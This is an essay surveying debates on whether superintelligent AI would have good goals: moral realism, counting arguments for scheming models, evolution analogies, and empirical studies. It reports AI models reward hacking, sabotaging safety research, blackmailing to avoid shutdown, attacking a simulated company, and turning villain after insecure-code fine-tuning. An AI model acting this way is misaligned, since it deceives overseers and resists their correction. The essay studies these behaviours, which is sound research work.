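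In his 2021 reply, Häggström wrote that moral facts would make a superintelligence good only if they exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that learns them acts on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that if they did, most of his argument would fail, including his answer to Lindenfors.

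Moral realism by itself is popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted it or leaned towards it. If they are right, a superintelligence might well learn the moral facts, since it would be better than people at other kinds of reasoning. But moral facts could be harder to learn than physics. An engineer's mistake about steel may show up when a bridge collapses, whereas a mistaken moral belief need not lead to any failed prediction, so an AI might never find evidence that corrected it.

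Dung points out that a superintelligence could have moral knowledge without having the goal of acting on it. It could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no more wish to follow their advice than an atheist scholar of religious law has to follow that law. Knowing what people value is also different from caring about it. A con artist who understands loneliness very well can use that understanding to rob lonely people. Any AI that had to persuade people or predict their behavior would benefit from knowing their values, whatever its own goals were, so good answers to moral questions are only weak evidence that it cares about the answers.

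The objection therefore also assumes that moral knowledge motivates those who have it. Philosophers who think it does often appeal to motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that sincerely judging an act to be wrong necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation not to do it. As Bostrom noted, a stronger motivation can override this one. Many internalists also hold that this connection exists only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet whichever condition they choose.

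Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't help. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no pull to act on it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong, even when they say it is. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the AI had never made a genuine moral judgment, and everyone would still be dead.

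This is a good reply to anyone who treats internalism as a matter of what counts as a moral judgment. A follower of Immanuel Kant could make the bolder claim that amoralists have failed to understand something, and that greater rationality would give them both the understanding and the motivation. If this were true of every possible mind, and the motivation always outweighed other motives, the possibility claim would be false. But the Kantian would have to show that intelligence alone supplies what the amoralist lacks, and clever people who don't care about others make that doubtful.

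The survey suggests that few specialists hold both of the necessary views. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected or leaned against it. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real overlap is probably smaller, and some of those people hold only the weaker forms. A survey can't settle whether both views are true, but relying on them for safety would be rash.

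Even if the objection is entirely correct, a superintelligence that corrected its own goals might not keep humans alive. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure minus suffering, such a system would have reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium. Müller and Cannon also accept that human extinction might be the ethically best outcome, and say it would then be odd to call it a risk. Dung thinks that in such a case people probably ought not to resist.

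### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Other critics argue that intelligence and values depend on each other from the start. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may be bound up with learning to respond to its other features. He cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral responses without making it generally less capable. Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. That reply is inadequate if the responses Railton has in mind include motivation to act. But Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his argument bears on how likely one is to be moral.

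Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant when there are far too many possibilities to examine. Even in chess, 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10^88 sequences. Animals cope because their values direct their attention. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, so it doesn't have to learn about poison by being poisoned.

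Heylighen thinks language models cope in a similar way. They learn human values along with human knowledge, because the people who wrote their training text had both, and the values help make each answer sensible and acceptable. If a model were asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would look for better machines and materials, and he puts the probability that it would suggest using human bodies at zero. He also thinks that forcing a model to maximise a single quantity would bring back the frame problem and make it less intelligent.

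The frame problem shows that an intelligent system must ignore nearly everything, but not that it needs human values to decide what to ignore. Chess programs have no concern for anyone's welfare, and they deal with those 4 × 10^88 sequences by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win. Heylighen objects that a paperclip maximiser could never list every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, but people win wars without listing every obstacle either.

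His account of language models is more plausible, since they do learn from human writing. But that writing also describes murderers, swindlers and tyrants, and a model that can continue a crime novel has learned something about how criminals think. Experiments are needed to find out which of these patterns guide a model's behaviour after further training. Heylighen's argument could make the likelihood claim much less convincing for language models without affecting the possibility claim. He makes an important exception for AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves, which he says could evolve values that conflict with human ones, for example if they needed electricity that people were using.

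### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects the idea that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. She also rejects the opposite view, "diagonality", that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents want the same thing. She roughly guesses that the true relationship is only three degrees from diagonal, though she admits that it's unclear what this number measures.

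One of Taylor's arguments is that goals depend on concepts, which change as an agent learns. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, then learns that there is no heaven and can't simply keep its goal. The problem also affects goals about things that exist, such as paperclips, because "paperclip" is an everyday concept with no exact counterpart in fundamental physics. An AI that came to describe the world in terms of physics would have to decide what counted as a paperclip, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts.

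She also argues that reflection changes values directly. Someone who thinks hard about personal identity may stop caring whether their future self is made of the same atoms. That looks like a change in what they value and is hard to explain as only a better prediction.

Taylor also argues that an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. Suppose an agent thinks two possible worlds are equally likely. Plan A is worth 10 in the first world and nothing in the second, while plan B is worth nothing in the first and 8 in the second. The agent chooses A, by 5 to 4. Another agent gives the first world a probability of only 20% but cares four times as much about what happens there. It also chooses A, by 8 to 6.4. The two agents would make the same choice whenever it depended only on these two worlds, so their choices wouldn't distinguish them. Taylor infers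 that if greater intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, it probably changes its values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that some parts of an agent's beliefs and values change with reflection and others don't.

These are good reasons to doubt the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can keep almost any goal without extra difficulty. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds that an AI would have to spend effort translating a crude goal into each new set of concepts, and could fall behind its competitors as a result. But the essay concedes that an AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent rivals from arising.

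Neither essay is very reassuring. An AI whose idea of a paperclip changed after it learned more physics might still want something no human wants. Taylor explicitly denies that her thesis implies superintelligent systems would be morally good. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai argued that aligning AI is still just as important if superintelligent systems can end up with different values and only some of those match what our values are or should be.

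Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The AI might be able to settle on only a limited number of these goals, which is close to Taylor's view. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis allows, but the AI's starting goals, which would come from its training, would still determine which goal it settled on.

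## What goals training is likely to produce

If an AI's starting goals come from its training, the likelihood claim depends on which goals training tends to produce. Developers can't write a goal into a neural network. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, only makes the network more likely to behave in ways that score well on the training examples. Two models that do the same thing on every example get the same score, even if they do it for different reasons and would act differently in other situations.

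### Different goals, same reward

Suppose developers train a model on medical questions, using doctors as raters who approve every true answer and reject every false one. A model that aims to tell the truth gets a perfect score. So does a model that aims to tell people what they already believe, because the doctors believe the truth. If someone who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds asks after release whether to take some, the truthful model answers no, but the flattering one answers yes.

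The developers could then add 20 questions from people with false beliefs and reward only the true answers. The flattering model would score zero on these, so training would select against it. But a model whose goal is to give whatever answers the developers reward would still get full marks.

| Goal | Original 1,000 questions | 20 added questions | User who is wrong | Question the developers get wrong |
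|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1,000 | 20 | True answer | True answer |
| Tell people what they believe | 1,000 | 0 | User's mistake | Whatever the user believes |
| Say what the developers will reward | 1,000 | 20 | True answer | Developers' mistake |

If the developers got some of the training answers wrong, the truthful model would score lower than the one that aims for reward. AI Frontiers describes a more extreme case, in which an AI learns to make people express approval, then gains more power and drugs them so that they express happiness.

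A real model's goals may be less tidy than any of these. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and most likely a mixture of many such things.

When several goals earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one the model learns. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever, apart from the data, leads a learning process to one solution over another. Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple solutions, but nobody knows exactly what counts as simple for a network. Most of the disagreement about the likelihood claim is about which goals this bias favours.

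### The counting argument

One response to this ignorance is to count the goals that fit a model's behavior in training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this idea to "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A schemer, which performs well in training because it expects this to bring it power later, could want paperclips, staples or happiness. As long as it cares about the long term and understands that it is in training, it would collect coins as diligently as any other model. A model that isn't a schemer has to want something closely tied to the reward, such as the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Far more goals therefore lead to high reward with scheming than without it, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

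Carlsmith does not accept the argument in this strict form. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, because they don't arrange the parts at random. In a made-up example, he supposes there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, or about 10^30 to one. If each step of training could halve the range of goals, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and training a very large model may take more than a million. But the steps would help only if something in training worked against schemers.

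A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its long-term goal and keep looking for chances to defect, and this extra reasoning could reduce its reward. Before a model understands that it is in training, any long-term goal that distracts it from the task will also lower its score. But once it does understand, becoming a schemer might be the easiest way for it to improve its score.

Carlsmith is more persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument, though he describes it as "unprincipled and informal". On this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied,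 real-world tasks.

### Why the same argument fails for addition

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. For example, there are vastly more ways for a network to memorise its training sums than to learn addition, because a network that has only memorised can give any answer to sums it hasn't seen, while one that has learned to add must get them all right.

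Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 pairs. The number of functions that fit all 992 is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining pairs right, yet real networks learn to add pairs that weren't in their training set.

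Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some to do well on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had weights quite close to those of good networks, but ordinary training didn't produce them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely if they have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a straight line drawn at random from one point on a circle to another is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle.

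- If you pick the two endpoints at random, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the chance is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line, and "a random goal" is no better defined. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

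### Answers to Belrose and Pope

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects, in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, that they count functions when they should count settings of a network's weights. A simple rule uses little of a network's capacity and leaves the rest free to vary, so many more settings implement a simple rule than a complicated one. Anyone who counts settings will therefore expect networks to learn addition. Byrnes adds that a schemer would also get the sums right. Success on new problems shows that a network has learned a general skill, but the network could use that skill to pursue almost any goal.

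This defends the counting argument against the addition example but also makes it much weaker. If simple goals are more likely, the result of training depends on which goals are simple for a network to learn, and that can't be learned by counting possible goals. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, though he thinks the difference may hardly matter in a powerful AI.

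Belrose and Pope also overreach when they write that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want". A comment on their essay points out that this would be magic. Instead, developers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and they change the training data when they don't like the result.

Another commenter describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how well this can work. They trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training rounds fixed the problem. The network could have learned some bizarre rule that also fit the altered levels, but it didn't. That is encouraging, though the researchers knew which two goals to separate, and the network was much too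 simple to scheme.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal distinct from its learned habits. They are probably right that networks have no separate component that specifies a goal, as the utility function does in the workshop program. But companies are training agents to work towards an outcome for days and to get around obstacles. An agent that does this reliably could be dangerous even if its "goal" is only a convenient description of its habits.

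The discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety* includes a better way to think about how many possible goals are bad, using evolution as an example. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but mice have legs because evolution favoured them. The proportion of possible goals that are bad is some evidence about an AI's goals when nobody knows anything about how its goals are selected, but people know a fair amount about training. That proportion can't support near-certainty that an AI will have bad goals, though the failure of the strict counting argument doesn't bring the risk down to 0.1%.

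### Evolution and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on evolution, the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Evolution favoured whatever helped genes spread, so in effect it trained people only to reproduce. But people ended up wanting ice cream, friendship and music, and they invented contraception.

The supplement's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* page explains how this might happen. A squirrel hoards nuts by instinct. To hoard them as part of a plan to have offspring, it would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain that could do that. Similarly, genes could link the taste of sugar to pleasure more easily than they could give people a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever crude tendencies improve a model's performance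 early in training, and they think a superintelligence could inherit a jumble of them.

They also report an online poll in which Yudkowsky and Soares asked people to imagine paying one dollar so that a million children born the next year would each carry one of their chromosomes. Genetically, this is worth about 21,739 children of one's own. Of more than 1,500 people, 48.9% refused. (The offer came from "a shady superbeing", and they advise against taking the poll too seriously.)

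Kraus notes that evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineers who could pause it, check how things were going, add clever tests and make changes. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, points out that evolution couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream. Developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want, but only in situations they think of and can stage, and no safe test can give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world.

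Christiano suggests animal breeding as a closer comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks that if someone bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the current range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that the method would keep working far beyond current human ability if the breeders were careful.

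*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* presents dog breeding as somewhat reassuring evidence about the goals that training produces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. But the essay acknowledges that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners who loved them more. Breeders also get traits they didn't select for, such as pugs' breathing problems.

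Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, raise a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so they compare it to the learning a person does. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree, and in that case the training produces the values it was meant to.

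Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying, so the simpler way for evolution to make people seem friendly was to make many of them really friendly. A large network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to seem friendly in each kind of conversation without caring about anyone.

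Both sides may be right. Direct control over the weights makes it easier to get the behaviour that developers test for, but it also means there is less need for a single underlying motive to produce all of that behaviour. A network made up of thousands of separate habits is unlikely to pursue an alien goal single-mindedly. Something would first have to organise the habits, and we can't predict the result from either analogy.

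### Learning from human writing

Squirrels never evolved a concept of reproductive fitness, and people took thousands of years to work it out. A language model can define it, and can also explain honesty, kindness and what people want from a companion, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers can use post-training to connect these concepts to a model's behaviour, so they don't have to create human values from nothing. For example, models trained to help people in distress often recognise an irrational belief and gently question it.

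This makes the intended goal easier to learn, but it also makes some other goals easier to learn. In the medical example, human writing describes both telling the truth and telling the boss what he wants to hear. Carlsmith expects advanced models, whether or not they are schemers, to have detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. He therefore doubts that a schemer's goal would be much simpler than an honest model's, which weakens one argument for expecting schemers.

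Yudkowsky and Soares reply that imitating people is different from sharing their values. You can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they write that a model that plays a sea captain doesn't turn into one, and that a model that acts friendly needn't be kind.

On another page of the supplement, they accept that learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say this doesn't help much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which makes success astronomically more likely but still hopeless. This comparison assumes what they need to show, because it treats training as random, and gradient descent does not adjust weights at random.

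The sea captain example is more convincing. A model can play thousands of characters, so its ability to play a kind one is little evidence that it is kind. But companies train a model to play much the same character in nearly every conversation, including when it uses tools and does real work. If that character's values determine what the system does, it may not matter that the model began by imitating. A human actor has a life and plans of his own outside the play, and researchers would need experiments to find out whether a language model has anything similar.

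Even a model that shared human values might not be safe. Those values include ambition and revenge as well as kindness, and no one has ever had the power of a superintelligence, so we don't know how people would use it.

### Whether the theory makes predictions

Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that anyone could test on existing systems. The supplement does list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by an early version of Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks, antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the list fits "human drives" better.

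The critics also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI models. The supplement calls it weak evidence because companies trained the models to behave that way. By that reasoning, the critics write, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

The complaint is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky and Soares do point to a prediction about existing systems that seems to have come true. They say that theorists predicted for decades that an AI would learn to win approval instead of doing people good, and they cite flattering chatbots as confirmation. But it's doubtful how much this helps their case. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* attributes the flattery to the training objective, since companies wanted users to enjoy talking to the model. If so, the companies got what they trained for, which contradicts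 the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on the subject, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replies that some dangers won't appear until AI systems are very capable, so the lack of evidence today proves little. This is a fair reason to take the theory seriously, but it is much weaker support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it.

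Barnett and colleagues are right that if bad behaviour is evidence that a model has strange goals, good behaviour must be evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a model with strange goals would misbehave in 10% of unusual tests and a well-meaning one in 1%. A single failure multiplies the odds that the model has strange goals by 10. Each pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 passes to cancel one failure. This assumes that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. A scheming model that recognised every test could pass them all, and its good behaviour would then be no evidence against strange goals.

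## What values trained models have shown

If training gives a model an arbitrary goal from the many that earn reward, researchers should sometimes find models that want things no person would want. If models instead take their values from human writing, their faults should resemble human faults. Since 2025, researchers have looked for evidence on these theories by asking models what they prefer, training them badly on purpose, and studying what agents do when a task goes wrong.

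### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models had values of their own or only repeated opinions from their training text, as many researchers used to assume. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike, and asked each model to choose which of two it would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They asked every question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

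They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Their formula allows for some inconsistency:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y.
- μ(x) and μ(y) are the average utilities of the two outcomes.
- σ²(x) and σ²(y) measure how much those utilities vary from one answer to the next.
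- Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

For example, if x is worth one unit more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If a model's answers had no underlying order, no set of utilities would predict them well.

The utilities predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' answers were circular for less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

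These results make it more plausible that capable models have something like goals. But stating a preference about an imaginary asteroid has no consequences for the model, and the study doesn't show that any model would work for months to bring about an outcome it prefers.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model never stated these exchange rates, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences if asked directly. They calculated the rates by fitting curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a small difference in utility becomes a large ratio. If the slope is 1, a gap of 0.7 between two countries means a rate of two to one, and a gap of 2.3 means ten to one. The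 bias may be real, but the model's choices were less deliberate than "ten to one" suggests.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, though a few capable ones were exceptions. The larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist retraining, but it is what one would expect from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

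The models' rankings became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because companies train them on much of the same text. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces an arbitrary goal each time. But when Anthropic researchers later asked models from four developers more than 300,000 questions that set one value against another, each model had its own priorities.

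Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. The Llama model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% afterwards, including on questions outside the training set. This shows that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a target, but because the assembly was simulated, it doesn't show that the target was what real citizens want.

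### Insecure code and the villain

Training can also change a model's values by accident. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Its 6,000 examples showed an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

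In the experiment's controls, a model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore didn't cause the change, which depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with several other datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had received no safety training. Other researchers produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The training does more than switch off a model's refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that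 the affected models may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

The leading explanation is that pre-training taught the model to imitate liars and criminals. An assistant that secretly plants security holes is behaving like a malicious character, and training may more easily make the whole assistant resemble that character than change only how it writes code. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in the model's activations, which they called a "toxic persona", that is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The misalignment gets worse when this pattern is strengthened and lessens when it is weakened.

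A bad character may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that insecure-code training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper repeats the training on GPT-4o and three other models, with secure code as the control. When a model was asked to play a variety of people, its activations varied less after insecure-code training than those of the original model or the control.

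Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite emergent misalignment as a case of developers getting something they didn't train for. Someone who looked only at the dataset would have expected the model to program badly, not to advocate enslaving humanity. But the model behaved like a stock villain from human fiction, which is nearly the opposite of an alien with incomprehensible preferences.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven from question to question, and that the model's activations before the harmful training helped predict where it would appear. If the model had acquired a single evil purpose, its behaviour should have been more consistent across questions.

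### When cheating spreads

Companies sometimes reward their assistants for cheating without meaning to, though they don't deliberately train them to sabotage code. Researchers call this cheating "reward hacking". The model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether reward hacking leads to worse misbehaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, in some cases by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding exercises from Anthropic's training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do badly on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with imaginary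 criminals and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. It worked better to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but mostly didn't become misaligned in other ways. Betley and colleagues' result with the security class was similar, in that the same behaviour had much less effect on the model's character when the context made it innocent.

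Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on documents about cheating. The model sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar exercises but did not become broadly misaligned.

In 2026 Anthropic tried again on a larger scale, training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real exercises in which cheating was possible. This time the model misbehaved seriously in simulations, including one based on an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that the variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, whereas eight of the company's production models never did. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high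 score. In tests with no obvious grader or reward for misbehaving, it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

This is close to the model in the medical example that gives whatever answers its developers will reward. OpenAI calls such behaviour reward-seeking, and points out that a model might want approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other goal, for instance by keeping developers from modifying it. The second kind would be a schemer. The Opus variant looks like the first kind, since it seems to have cared only about its score on the current task.

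### Steady aims or a hot mess

A model that attacks a company to get a better score is at least pursuing something. Many AI failures look more random than this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much differs from one attempt to the next. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and used a standard decomposition from statistics:

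error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of its results around their average. An error-incoherence of 0% means the model fails in the same way every time, and 100% means its failures have no consistent direction. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary agents on a programming task with a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

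| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

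The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less consistent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course.

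Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The table gives some reason for caution about this conclusion. The second agent's failures count as more incoherent only because it fails less often. By the same arithmetic, an agent that attacked someone in one run out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 99%, however carefully it planned the attack. The measure shows whether a failure repeats from run to run, so a high error-incoherence doesn't rule out that the agent followed a single plan throughout the run in which it failed.

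The researchers make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. They worry that consistent pursuit of that wrong thing will come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. This seems to have happened with the Opus variant. The researchers think their own tasks had no serious flaws in what training rewarded, so their results are evidence against goals that arise without being rewarded, but give little reassurance about goals that developers reward by mistake.

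### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

If the effects of bad training can spread well beyond its examples, perhaps those of good training can too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude did this and how to stop it.

They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model didn't use tools or act alone. When the model faced a dramatic situation as an agent, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how AIs in stories behave in such situations. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

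The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the unethical option in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
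| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour did surprisingly little until the examples included the reasons for it. The most encouraging result came from training on conversations in which a person has a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations are so unlike the test that the model could hardly have learned to recognise the test scenarios from them. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The model misbehaved 19% of the time when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave.

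In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training.

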